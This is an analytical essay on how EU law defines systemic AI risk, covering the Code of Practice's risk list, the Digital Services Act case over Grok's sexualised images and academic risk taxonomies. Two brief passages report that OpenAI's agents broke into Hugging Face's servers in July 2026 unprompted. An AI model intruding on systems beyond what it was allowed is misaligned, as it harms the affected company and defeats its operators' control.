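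The charge of speculation looks much weaker now than it did in early 2025. Hugging Face described loss of control as "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face's own servers makes the risk hard to dismiss as fiction, although the damage was limited and the incident is little evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. The study of biological weapons is also out of date, because today's models are far more capable. The complaint about unclear definitions holds up better, since the final text still doesn't specify how many people must be affected, or how strongly, before persuasion becomes harmful manipulation.

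Hugging Face and CDT disagreed over whether the mandatory list should be longer or shorter, but their views were closer than their proposals suggest. Both wanted the Code to focus more on harms that people already suffer, and Hugging Face thought discrimination was one of the better-grounded entries on the original list.

### The argument from specificity

Among several reasons for their choice, the drafters said in the March 2025 draft that they had revised the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities.

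The wording of Article 3(65) supports them, because a risk to fundamental rights must still be "specific" to count as systemic. If mentioning rights made every large risk to rights systemic, mentioning health would do the same for health, and the word "specific" would have no purpose.

Recital 110 supports the critics, because it gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk. But it also lists weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so it is equally a problem for Hugging Face's proposal. The negotiators' letter is weaker evidence, because courts interpret the text that lawmakers adopted and usually give little weight to what some of them later say they meant.

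It is easier to criticise how the drafters applied their test. They don't explain in their summary of changes why manipulation passes it and discrimination fails. Hugging Face saw no convincing evidence that the best models played a major part in misinformation on online platforms. CDT cites research in which larger models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against it. If both were right, the test would have removed manipulation from the list and kept discrimination. Research on one dialect can't settle the matter, but it shows that the answer depends on evidence, and the drafters set out none for either risk.

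### Whether rights risks belong to models or systems

The drafters accepted that the risks they had removed were serious, but thought other laws would deal with them better, including the Act's own rules for AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

There is a good argument for dealing with discrimination downstream. Suppose a model scores job applicants 5 points lower out of 100 if their German contains small mistakes. A newspaper hiring an editor has a legitimate reason to care about those mistakes. A warehouse may not, and if the lower scores mostly affect immigrants, it could be breaking the law. The model's developer can measure the 5-point penalty but doesn't know which job the score is for, where the employer sets the cut-off or whether a person reviews the result.

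CDT replies that the other laws leave gaps:

- **The Act's rules for AI systems:** Many systems built on a powerful model are not high-risk, so the strictest rules don't apply to them. The provider of a high-risk system must manage only those risks that it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving users technical information. It may be unable to do either about a bias in someone else's model.
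- **The GDPR:** Authorities decide case by case whether a model contains personal data in the law's sense, and the steps they recommend to developers are not binding.
- **The Digital Services Act:** Its duty to assess systemic risks applies only to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- **The Digital Markets Act:** It applies only to companies that the Commission has named as gatekeepers, and it doesn't require them to assess risks to fundamental rights.

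Article 55 is also hard to reconcile with the drafters' argument. It requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development or its "use", so they can't exclude a risk merely because it depends on what customers do. The mandatory risks also depend on what customers do. Hugging Face argued, for instance, that manipulation depends too much on context to evaluate in the model alone.

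The drafters had taken a different view in December 2024, when they included discrimination in the mandatory list. One of their criteria for that list was whether a provider could meaningfully assess the risk at the level of the model. They dropped the criterion in March 2025 because such practical considerations might change or depend on a signatory's circumstances. That reason doesn't explain why discrimination had become less suitable for a developer to assess.

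Some risks to rights have a cause that only the developer can remove. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues give the example of LAION-5B, a large image dataset that developers used to train AI models. Outside researchers found child sexual abuse material in it, which was possible only because the dataset was open. Most developers keep their training data secret. A firm that builds an image editor on one of their models can block certain requests, but it can't search the training data or retrain the model without any abusive images.

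The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, compared general-purpose models to car engines, for which regulators set safety standards instead of certifying every vehicle that contains them. The comparison is a better argument for checking both the models and the products built on them, because European regulators also approve each type of car as a whole, and a car with a safe engine can still have bad brakes.

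Discrimination could be handled in the same way. The developer would measure how the model treats different groups and share the results with downstream providers, who would test their own products for their own uses. But CDT found that the March 2025 draft didn't provide for this exchange. The draft required developers to document how they looked for bias in their training data, but not to share this documentation with downstream providers by default. The recruitment firm would therefore have been responsible for testing its product without that information.

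As the drafters expected, other laws can sometimes fill gaps in the Code. The Omnibus ban on sexual image systems covered one of the disputed risks, but it came more than a year after the drafters had relied on existing laws.

### The argument from existing practice

According to *Civil society's urgent warning* (5Rights Foundation, Ada Lovelace Institute and colleagues, 2025), the chairs also aimed in their explainer to make compliance with the Code "as easy as possible" through a type of safety framework that many companies already used.

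This reason has the least support in the Act. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate models with state-of-the-art tools, which is a good reason for copying companies' best testing methods, but not for basing the choice of risks on what they usually test for. Article 56 requires the drafters to take international approaches into account, and Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues point out that almost all the examples in recital 110 come from one of them, the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct. That code includes bias, discrimination and privacy.

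The companies' frameworks covered much less. 5Rights Foundation and colleagues found that all but one of the frameworks cited in the explainer failed to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse material. Google's and Meta's left out bias and discrimination. A list based on such frameworks will tend to omit the same risks. Hugging Face had given the same warning about the original draft.

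The practical case is more persuasive. Signing is voluntary, and a code that most large developers refuse to sign would achieve little. A test that already exists is also more useful in the short term than a duty nobody knows how to carry out. 5Rights Foundation and colleagues feared that the pressure to win signatures had gone too far, and Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues saw the change as a sign of corporate influence. They report that a participant at a drafting workshop spoke of reducing companies' duties so that Europe wouldn't miss out on AI innovations. Lawmakers can consider that concern when they write the Act, but it isn't evidence of what the Act means.

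### What the final text requires for rights risks

The final Code leaves discrimination off the mandatory list, but considering it is no longer optional. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that signatories must consider risks to fundamental rights when they compile their list of possible risks.

A provider therefore has to consider large-scale discrimination before ruling it out as a systemic risk. If the provider classifies the risk as systemic, it must analyse it, set criteria for how much risk is acceptable and reduce the risk if necessary. Unlike the criteria for the four specified risks, these don't have to be risk tiers. If the provider decides the risk isn't systemic, the Code requires no further work on it.

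The critics won a requirement that providers consider whether discrimination is a systemic risk, but each provider makes that decision for itself. If it classifies discrimination as systemic, it has to pay for more tests and may have to delay a release if the results are bad. It has to defend a decision not to do so only if the AI Office challenges it.

The AI Office may have little reason to do so. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, for providers who adhere to the Code, the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether they follow it. A provider that went through the procedure honestly and rejected discrimination as "not specific" would probably have followed the Code, though a court might later read Article 55 differently.

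The Commission could reduce this uncertainty by explaining in guidelines what "specific" means and how it applies to discrimination. The AI Office noted in the December 2024 draft that systemic risk must mean the same for all providers, including those that don't sign the Code, and that part of the list might be better placed in its own guidelines. Guidelines would also address the legislators' complaint that the drafters of a voluntary code had interpreted a central term of the Act.

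### Evidence on risks beyond the four

The lists of risks that signatories have drawn up since 2025 would be the best evidence of how the compromise works, but outsiders can't easily examine them. Signatories send their full model reports to the AI Office but have to publish only summaries, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A summary might leave out which risks the company considered and rejected, and why.

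The company frameworks that 5Rights Foundation and colleagues examined date from before the final Code, when companies could choose which risks to cover. Most chose risks similar to the four that the Code makes mandatory. Some signatories would therefore be likely to add few others unless the AI Office pressed them, but the frameworks aren't evidence of what any signatory has done under the Code.

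Published test results can also mislead readers about which risks a developer treats as systemic. A developer may measure bias because its customers ask about it, and still conclude that discrimination isn't a systemic risk. A model report would show that a signatory had gone beyond the four mandatory risks only if it identified a further risk as systemic under the Code and stated how much of that risk the company would accept. The AI Office could publish a count of these further risks across all signatories without revealing any company's secrets.

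## The Digital Services Act and the Grok image case

The Code's drafters expected other laws, including the Digital Services Act (DSA), to deal with discrimination. The DSA, the EU's law on online platforms, also uses the term "systemic risk", but instead of defining it, the law lists kinds of harm that the largest platforms and search engines must look for. The European Commission has been applying this approach to the AI chatbot Grok since January 2026, after Grok produced sexualised images of real people on the social network X.

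### A list of harms and a count of users

Under Article 33, the duties apply to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Commission designates each as a very large online platform or a very large online search engine. According to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*, the Commission had designated 28 services by the end of August 2026.

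Article 34 requires these services to assess four categories of systemic risk:

- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including non-discrimination and media pluralism
- negative effects on civic debate, elections and public security
- negative effects related to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being

Hacker and colleagues describe the list as non-exhaustive. They think it can cover environmental damage, which it doesn't mention, because such damage affects health and rights. Each service has to examine its own design, including its recommendation algorithms, and any "related systems". Article 35 then requires it to reduce the risks. An outside auditor checks the service every year, and the maximum fine is 6 percent of global annual revenue, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online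 Search Engine" In The EU*.

The number of users determines which services have these duties, much as the threshold of 10²⁵ operations does for AI models. But the DSA doesn't treat systemic risk as unique to large services. A forum with 5 million users could spread the same illegal content as one with 50 million, but the law doesn't require the smaller one to write an assessment. A large platform also can't exclude a risk because older platforms pose it too, whereas a model's provider might be able to under the AI Act's "specific" condition.

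### Spread among users and spread down the value chain

Both laws address harm that spreads. Hacker and colleagues point out that the DSA deals with "horizontal" spread from user to user, while the AI Act deals with "vertical" spread from a model into the products that firms build on it.

A hypothetical example shows why the recommendation algorithm matters for the first kind. Suppose 1,000 people see a fake image and three out of every 1,000 viewers repost it. If each repost reaches 300 new people, the next round has 900 viewers, the round after that has 810, and the total never exceeds 10,000 (1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.9)). If the platform's algorithm shows each repost to 400 new people instead, every round is 1.2 times as large as the last. After ten rounds of reposts, about 32,000 people have seen the image, and the number is still growing.

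A fault in a model automatically affects every product that uses the model, and the developer can correct it for all of them at once. An image spreads when people share it, and a platform can slow that spread by changing its algorithm, without changing the model that made the image. Neither the developer nor the platform can delete the copies that people have already saved.

Some risks spread in only one of these ways. If a model helps someone make a weapon in a private conversation, other users don't see it, so a platform could easily miss the risk in its assessment. But the images on X spread mostly among users.

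### What Grok produced, and how researchers counted it

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of X, which Musk also controls, could ask it to alter photographs posted there, and they told it to undress women and children in real photographs. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports that the flood of these images began on 31 December 2025, after Musk shared a Grok-generated image of himself in a bikini. X did not restrict the feature until 8 January 2026.

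The best-known counts come from the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. The Decoder cites at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. El Español's *Bruselas lanza otro expediente sancionador contra X por las imágenes sexualizadas* (2026) gives the CCDH's higher estimate of 3 million, of which 23,000 showed minors. The CCDH figure includes men and children as well as women and amounts to about 65 percent of the images Grok produced, which implies a total of about 4.6 million.

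The CCDH checked a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled up the results. Its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images that appear to show children is based on about 100 such images in the sample. With so few cases, chance alone could put the true number between roughly 19,000 and 28,000, and reviewers can also misjudge a person's age. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but the figure is a central estimate, not a minimum. Also, not every sexualised image meets the legal definition of abuse material.

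The uncertainty hardly affects the case against X, since even 19,000 such images would be a disaster. A bigger limitation is that these figures measure how many images Grok made, not how many people saw them. Measuring how far the harm spread among users would require X's own data on views and reposts.

### The investigations

On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened formal proceedings against X. According to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026), the Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of illegal content, gender-based violence, and harm to physical and mental well-being, and whether it submitted a special risk report before adding Grok's functions. The DSA requires such a report before a platform introduces a function that critically affects its risks.

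X had already made some changes by then, but the Commission considered them insufficient. A spokesperson said that X had to eliminate the images completely, not just limit them, according to El Español. The Commission also extended its December 2023 investigation to cover X's switch to a recommendation system that uses Grok.

Indonesia and Malaysia also temporarily blocked access to Grok, and the British media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation. Vergnolle links to a March 2026 Le Monde report that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value.

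The Commission had not reached a decision on Grok by 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it opened the case. It had fined X €120 million in December 2025, but for other breaches: misleading blue checkmarks, poor transparency about advertising and restricted access to data for researchers. Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted X's proposed remedies for those breaches on 15 July 2026, but this does not settle the Grok case.

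Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentions Grok as a possible risk. In one report, X calls child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still rates its spread as a low risk. She argues that X should have assessed Grok because every version is either part of X's service or a related system. Her full study has not yet appeared, and X could dispute her reading of the law, but it is hard to see how a chatbot that posts images on X could be unrelated to X.

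### Capability or distribution

Whether the AI Act's rules for models with systemic risk apply depends largely on what caused the harm. Hacker and colleagues cite research on "nudification" with non-frontier image models, so many of the same images would probably have appeared if X had offered its users an older image model instead of Grok. If xAI had offered Grok's image editing only in a separate app with no public feed, people could still have made the images and shared them elsewhere, but Grok would not have posted them directly on a network with more than 100 million EU users.

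This comparison suggests that distribution mattered more than advanced capabilities. The timing weakly supports this, because the flood of images followed a post by Musk, and the reports do not show a sudden improvement in the model beforehand. Capability still played a part, since better models produce more convincing images from shorter instructions.

A model's safeguards also matter, because even a highly capable model can refuse to undress people in images. Vergnolle cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025. She also mentions a lawsuit claiming that xAI failed to use standard safeguards. If that claim is true, xAI could have prevented much of the harm without making the model less capable or changing X's recommendation algorithm.

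| Question | DSA | AI Act's rules for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duties? | X, which had 112 million monthly users in the EU at its designation in 2023 | xAI, if the model behind Grok is in the class |
| Does the harm count? | Yes, in several of the four categories | Doubtful, because older models can do the same |
| How does the harm spread? | From user to user on X | From the model into X and any other product that uses it |
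| What does the company have to do before launch? | Send the Commission a risk report if the function critically affects X's risks | Assess the risk if it decides that the risk is systemic |

A provider that has signed the Code must consider intimate images made without consent, but it could still decide that they aren't a systemic risk. X can't decide that under the DSA, which lists illegal content as a systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues conclude that the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does, and the Grok case supports their conclusion. The AI Act's approach is better for the weapon risk, which doesn't depend on a large audience.

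The DSA also has a gap, because it would not require the owner of a separate app with 2 million EU users to assess systemic risks, even if the app produced the same images. The Omnibus ban on such image systems covers that app regardless of how many users it has or how advanced its model is. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), the ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

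But the ban covers a narrower range of images than the counts of Grok's images do. The recitals of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) exclude realistic, partly nude images of adults that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. The ban may therefore not cover an image that puts a woman in a bikini without her consent. The DSA can still cover large numbers of such images through its categories on gender-based violence and well-being, even if the ban applies to none of them individually.

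### Recital 118 and the supervision of AI on platforms

A company that builds a model into a large platform could have to assess much the same risk twice, once under the AI Act and once under the DSA. Recital 118 of the AI Act is meant to prevent this. If a designated platform or search engine contains a model, authorities should presume that the company has met the corresponding duties under the AI Act, because it already has to manage risks under the DSA. The presumption ends if "significant systemic risks not covered" by the DSA emerge and are identified in the model.

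For harmful posts, this saves work without an obvious loss, provided that the platform's assessment includes the AI. X's reports left out Grok, so if the Commission had presumed from them that the AI Act's duties were met, it would have relied on an incomplete assessment.

The presumption works less well for a model that the company also sells to others. In its report, a platform may cover a chatbot's replies to the platform's own users, but it has no reason to cover a bank's use of the same model in loan software. It also would not normally test whether the model can break into other companies' servers.

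Hacker and colleagues therefore propose a combined assessment. The company would examine how AI changes the platform's existing risks, how the platform changes the model's risks, and which new risks arise only when the two are combined. For Grok, testing the model would show how often it generates an undressed image of someone when asked, and studying the platform would show how widely each image spreads. Only a combined assessment would show that a user can humiliate a stranger in front of thousands of people with one short message.

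The Omnibus has also changed who supervises AI on large platforms under the AI Act. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, a summary from before the final vote, says that the AI Office receives powers over AI systems that are, or are part of, a designated platform or search engine. The EU's statement on the political agreement, which appears in 1848's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, describes the same change. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* records that the office's exclusive competence under the adopted law began on 2 August 2026. National authorities remain in charge in some listed exceptions, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

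The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also enforces the DSA against the largest platforms. The Commission can now compare what a company reports about its platform with what it reports about its model. This should make an omission like X's easier to notice, although the Commission already had X's reports and Grok was publicly known.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first chatbot with this status. The Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function had an average of about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to 31 March 2026, about three and a half times the threshold for designation.

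The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can search the web but often answers without doing so. It is less clear how far the duties extend to answers given without a search. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT how to vote by post. If it searches the web and gives the wrong deadline, the error clearly falls within OpenAI's assessment of risks to elections. If it gives the same deadline from what it learned in training, OpenAI could argue that the error falls outside the assessment because the search function wasn't involved.

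In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) think the chat function may count as a "related system", which OpenAI would then have to assess. They note that the designation doesn't separate ChatGPT's functions, but that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not its messaging service. Even if the chat function doesn't count, they argue, OpenAI must examine how the model's training and design affect its search function's answers.

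The designation could make it easier to treat false information as a systemic risk. Under the AI Act, a provider can object that older models invent facts more often than new ones, but that comparison doesn't matter under the DSA. Hacker and colleagues place false claims about candidates or voting under the category for elections, and false claims about individuals under fundamental rights. Researchers approved by the authorities will also be able to request OpenAI's data to study these risks.

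OpenAI still has duties under the AI Act, and Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* warns that these and its duties under the Digital Services Act "do not map neatly" onto each other. Recital 118 may reduce the overlap for elections or public health, but it probably won't help with a risk such as the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, which involved no search engine users.

### Is an undefined list too easy to bend?

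Hacker and colleagues summarise several objections to the DSA's approach. Without a core definition of systemic risk, platforms can negotiate over what counts, and politicians can press the Commission to read the DSA's list of risks more narrowly or more broadly. Griffin argues that turning values as broad as the DSA's into specific measures inevitably leads to struggles between regulators, companies and campaigners. Palumbo asks whether lawmakers have given officials more political discretion than a democracy should. Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario describe a practical problem, which is that a computer scientist and a lawyer can both study the same platform competently and identify different systemic risks, with no agreed way to choose between them.

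X's silence about Grok is good evidence that companies can exploit unclear boundaries. But the unclear term in that case was "related systems", not the list of harms, since sexual images of children are clearly illegal content.

The DSA also faces political pressure. The Trump administration attacked the €120 million fine as an assault on free speech and imposed travel restrictions on Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had promoted the DSA. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government is joining Musk's attempt to overturn the fine. But the fine concerned fairly precise duties, such as keeping an archive of advertisements, so a clearer definition of systemic risk would not have prevented the dispute. The AI Act defines systemic risk and sets an exact numerical threshold, and governments have lobbied over that threshold.

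Supporters of the open list reply that it can cover services and harms that lawmakers did not foresee. ChatGPT didn't exist when the Commission drafted the DSA, yet the Commission could designate it without any change to the law. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* reports a preliminary finding over the "rabbit hole" effect of TikTok's recommendations, a harm that Article 34 doesn't name. The list also gives fundamental rights a secure place, because a large platform has to assess discrimination every time, whereas a model's provider may consider it under the Code and then drop it.

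The Commission can also enforce these broad duties when it chooses to. In May 2026 it fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for an inadequate risk assessment, according to The Paypers' *EC finds Temu in preliminary DSA breach*. Temu then had to submit a corrective plan, which the Commission approved in October. Vergnolle worries that if the Commission can't secure meaningful consequences for X, it will struggle even more with disinformation or addictive design, where the law is much less clear.

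## Taxonomies built by researchers

Researchers can list AI risks without getting governments and companies to agree to each entry, but they still have to decide what counts as evidence for including a risk. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) relied on existing academic literature. Other researchers have sorted risks by how the harm comes about, or borrowed criteria from fields such as finance and nuclear safety.

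### A taxonomy from 86 documents

Uuk and colleagues tested two searches in three academic databases. The first looked for documents that mentioned AI and contained words such as "systemic" and "risk", not necessarily next to each other. Of the results they checked, 13.4 percent were relevant. The second required exact phrases such as "systemic risk", "existential risk" or "societal harm". They chose this search because it raised the relevant share to 24.8 percent.

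The search produced 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three reviewers independently read every title and abstract and kept 112. They then rejected 26 of those, mostly for not discussing risks, and were left with 86.

"A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI" lists 13 categories of systemic risk, based on a quick reading of the documents it reviewed: control, democracy, discrimination, the economy, the environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security, and warfare. It also lists 50 sources of risk, from biased training data to competition between countries. The researchers called this a first version and planned a more thorough reading and several rounds of revision, but they don't appear to have published a later version.

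Uuk and colleagues adopt the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, but much of their material is older than the models the Act was written for. Of the 86 documents in their list, 52 are dated before 2023, when general-purpose chatbots were new or did not yet exist. Some concern much older kinds of AI, such as software that speeds up share trading. Uuk and colleagues also don't check whether each category is specific to high-impact capabilities, as Article 3(65) requires, so their taxonomy is a list of the large-scale risks of AI in general.

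### What a literature review can show

A review of this kind shows what academics write about. Uuk and colleagues state that they don't judge whether any of the risks is plausible, and they list the categories alphabetically.

Counting how many documents mention each risk wouldn't show how likely or severe that risk is. One of the 86 documents is about the danger of finding an alien AI during the search for extraterrestrial life, and its inclusion shows only that someone has studied the question. Five other documents share a co-author, Matthijs Maas, so the documents are not all independent of one another.

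The search terms also influence the result. Papers about the end of humanity will probably contain the phrase "existential risk", so the search will find them, but it will miss even a good study of errors in hiring software if the study never calls them a "societal harm".

The number of risks depends on how finely researchers divide them, so a higher count does not by itself mean that AI has become more dangerous. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) reports more than 1,700 entries, collected from many published frameworks, after adding about 200 in a single update.

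*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports experts' estimates of the chance that each of 24 risks would lead to a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts put the chance above 10 percent for 18 of the risks if companies and governments carried on as usual. With practical safeguards, five remained above 10 percent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

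These estimates are hard to interpret. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁸). The experts may not have meant to imply a probability that high, because the risks overlap, and one disaster could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". The definition of a catastrophe also equates a large financial loss with a million deaths.

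One framework in the MIT repository, by Li and colleagues, is based on 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI. Real incidents are firmer evidence than hypothetical ones, but a list of them leaves out any catastrophe that hasn't happened yet.

### Causes and characteristics among the risks

Some of the 13 categories in the Uuk taxonomy are not really harms. "Governance", for example, covers failures of regulation and oversight that happen because AI is hard to govern. A failed inspection hurts people only if it lets a dangerous model through, so it is better described as a cause of harm. The list of sources contains a very similar entry, "rapid development outpacing regulation".

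The category "irreversible change" describes how long a harm lasts. A nuclear war, a permanent dictatorship and the loss of an ecosystem would all be irreversible, but they already belong under warfare, power and the environment. Uuk and colleagues narrow the category to lasting changes in social structures, culture and relationships, which gives it some content of its own. The EU Code avoids the overlap by treating irreversibility as a characteristic that any risk might have.

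If an understaffed regulator approves a model without checking it properly, and the model then helps someone make a biological weapon, the case belongs under both governance and warfare. A company that scored each category and added the scores would count the event twice.

The list of sources also appears to come from a quick reading. It has separate entries for the ability to persuade and the widespread use of persuasion tools. It lists convincing deepfakes under "limitations in model generative accuracy", although they are dangerous because the model generates them accurately.

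Many of the sources are also outside a developer's control. A developer can improve incomplete training data but can't do much about "geopolitical competition for superiority". *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) may be more useful to engineers, since it covers model development, training and deployment, and lists both sources of risk and ways to manage it.

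### Misuse, accidents and structure

Another approach classifies harms by how they come about. By 2019, many people divided AI risks into misuse, in which someone uses AI to do harm, and accidents, in which an AI system does something its makers didn't intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both labels draw attention to the last step before the harm. They wanted analysts to consider structure too, meaning the incentives and competition surrounding the technology.

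One of their examples is a fatal 2018 crash involving a self-driving Uber car. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to its competitors. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. Better vision software would not have prevented the crash, and another engineer might have made the same decision under the same pressure.

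AI can also change the structure itself. A country with nuclear weapons normally deters an attack because it could strike back. If AI made it easier to track submarines and missile launchers, the country might fear losing that ability and feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. Any resulting war might not involve AI systems. Nobody would have misused AI and nothing would have malfunctioned, so a developer who tested the tracking software would find no fault in it.

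Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant structure to be an additional perspective on risk. The Uber crash, for example, was an accident that also had structural causes. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later commentary, accepts that one could define a category of risks for which structural causes are especially important, but warns that its boundaries would be vague.

Later taxonomies nevertheless have a similar third category. *Governing General Purpose AI* (Maham and Küspert, 2023), a policy brief for the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into unreliability, misuse and systemic risks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same division: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, including an advisory panel with members nominated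 by over 30 countries and international organisations.

### Two meanings of "systemic"

Bengio and colleagues define systemic risks as those that result from the widespread use of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. Their report covers two, effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. A footnote warns that the AI Act uses the term differently, and the differences are large:

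| Risk | Bengio and colleagues | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Malicious use | Specified systemic risk |
| Cyberattacks | Malicious use | Specified systemic risk |
| Manipulation | Malicious use | Specified systemic risk |
| Loss of control | Malfunction | Specified systemic risk |
| Unreliable answers | Malfunction | Source of risk |
| Job losses | Systemic risk | Provider decides |
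| Loss of human autonomy | Systemic risk | Provider decides |

None of the four risks that the Code requires every provider to assess is systemic in the report's sense, and the Code leaves both of the report's systemic risks to each provider's judgement. Bengio helped to write both documents, so the difference is unlikely to be a misunderstanding. The report classifies risks by how the harm comes about, while the Code, following the Act, classifies them by how large the harm could be and whether it comes from advanced capabilities.

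The report's categories give some idea of who could prevent a harm. A developer can try to stop misuse by refusing dangerous requests, and can correct many malfunctions by changing the model. It has much less influence over the labour market. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which writing jobs on one online platform fell by 2 percent, and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 percent, within four months of ChatGPT's release. Two national studies, from Denmark and the United States, found no discernible effect on overall employment. A company can't measure either result by testing its model before release.

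The Code's approach is better for deciding which risks deserve the most attention. "Malicious use" covers both starting an epidemic and making a fake image of a classmate, so a developer can't tell from the label alone which to examine first.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some events fit more than one of the report's classes. They discuss cyberattacks under malicious use, but when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the cause was a malfunction, because nobody had told them to do it. In the earlier example of 3,000 services that stop working after a faulty update, the update is a malfunction, but the damage is large because so many services depend on one model.

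The report is also narrower than its title suggests. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves broader concerns to others, including a United Nations panel. Its omission of bias is therefore not evidence that the problem has become less serious.

### Four criteria and four levels

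Hacker and colleagues collected definitions of systemic risk from finance, complexity science and nuclear safety, and derived four criteria from them:

- **Scale:** the harm affects large parts of a system.
- **Collective harm:** the damage to society can be greater than the sum of the harms to individuals.
- **Irreversibility:** the harm may be difficult or impossible to undo.
- **Complexity:** connections between parts of the system let the harm spread in ways that nobody can fully predict.

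These criteria are meant to show whether a risk is systemic, while the four levels, from a single model to a model built into an institution, show where it arises. Hacker and colleagues consider the Grok images on X a nearly perfect example of a risk from combining a model with a platform. Their example for institutions is police software that learns from biased records and entrenches the bias by directing officers accordingly.

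The level that covers several models shows why the distinction is useful. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10 percent of the same 100,000 creditworthy applicants. If their models make unrelated mistakes, only about 100 applicants (100,000 × 0.1³) are refused by all three. If the models learned from the same data and make identical mistakes, that number rises to 10,000. Each lender's error rate is 10 percent in both cases, so testing one model at a time would not reveal the difference.

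Risks at this level are also hard to classify. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) collects examples from earlier research and from areas such as smart electricity grids. It reports that patterns common to the scenarios were difficult to find, and leaves open how coherent a taxonomy of these risks could become.

### Whether the criteria exclude anything

Hacker and colleagues apply their criteria to discrimination, false information and environmental harm, and conclude that all three can be systemic risks.

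| Criterion | Discrimination | False information | Environmental harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Affects a large part of a protected group | Reaches people across the EU | Adds to climate change through energy and water use |
| Collective harm | Disadvantages add up and change society | People lose trust in information, including evidence in court | Damages ecosystems and public health |
| Irreversibility | An apology or a new version can't undo the exclusion | Corrections may not restore trust | Carbon stays in the atmosphere for centuries |
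| Complexity | Stereotypes affect jobs, housing and credit together | Falsehoods influence decisions and enter other products | A hotter planet needs more cooling, which uses more energy |

The criteria exclude isolated cases, such as a single discriminatory answer or a wrong birthday. They may even exclude the case of a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely linked to child murder, as long as such errors remain rare.

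It is much harder to think of a large harm that the criteria would exclude, because almost anything that hurts enough people will reduce their trust in something. Suppose criminals use a chatbot to defraud 100,000 pensioners of €1,000 each. The losses total €100 million, but each is separate and the banks could refund it, so the harm seems neither collective nor irreversible. However, some pensioners might stop trusting calls from their bank, and Hacker and colleagues accept a loss of trust as a collective harm in the case of false information.

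Hacker and colleagues don't set a minimum for any criterion or state how many criteria a risk must meet. An assessor therefore has to decide how much lost trust is enough, which is not much better than assuming that people know a systemic risk when they see one, an idea Hacker and colleagues rightly criticise.

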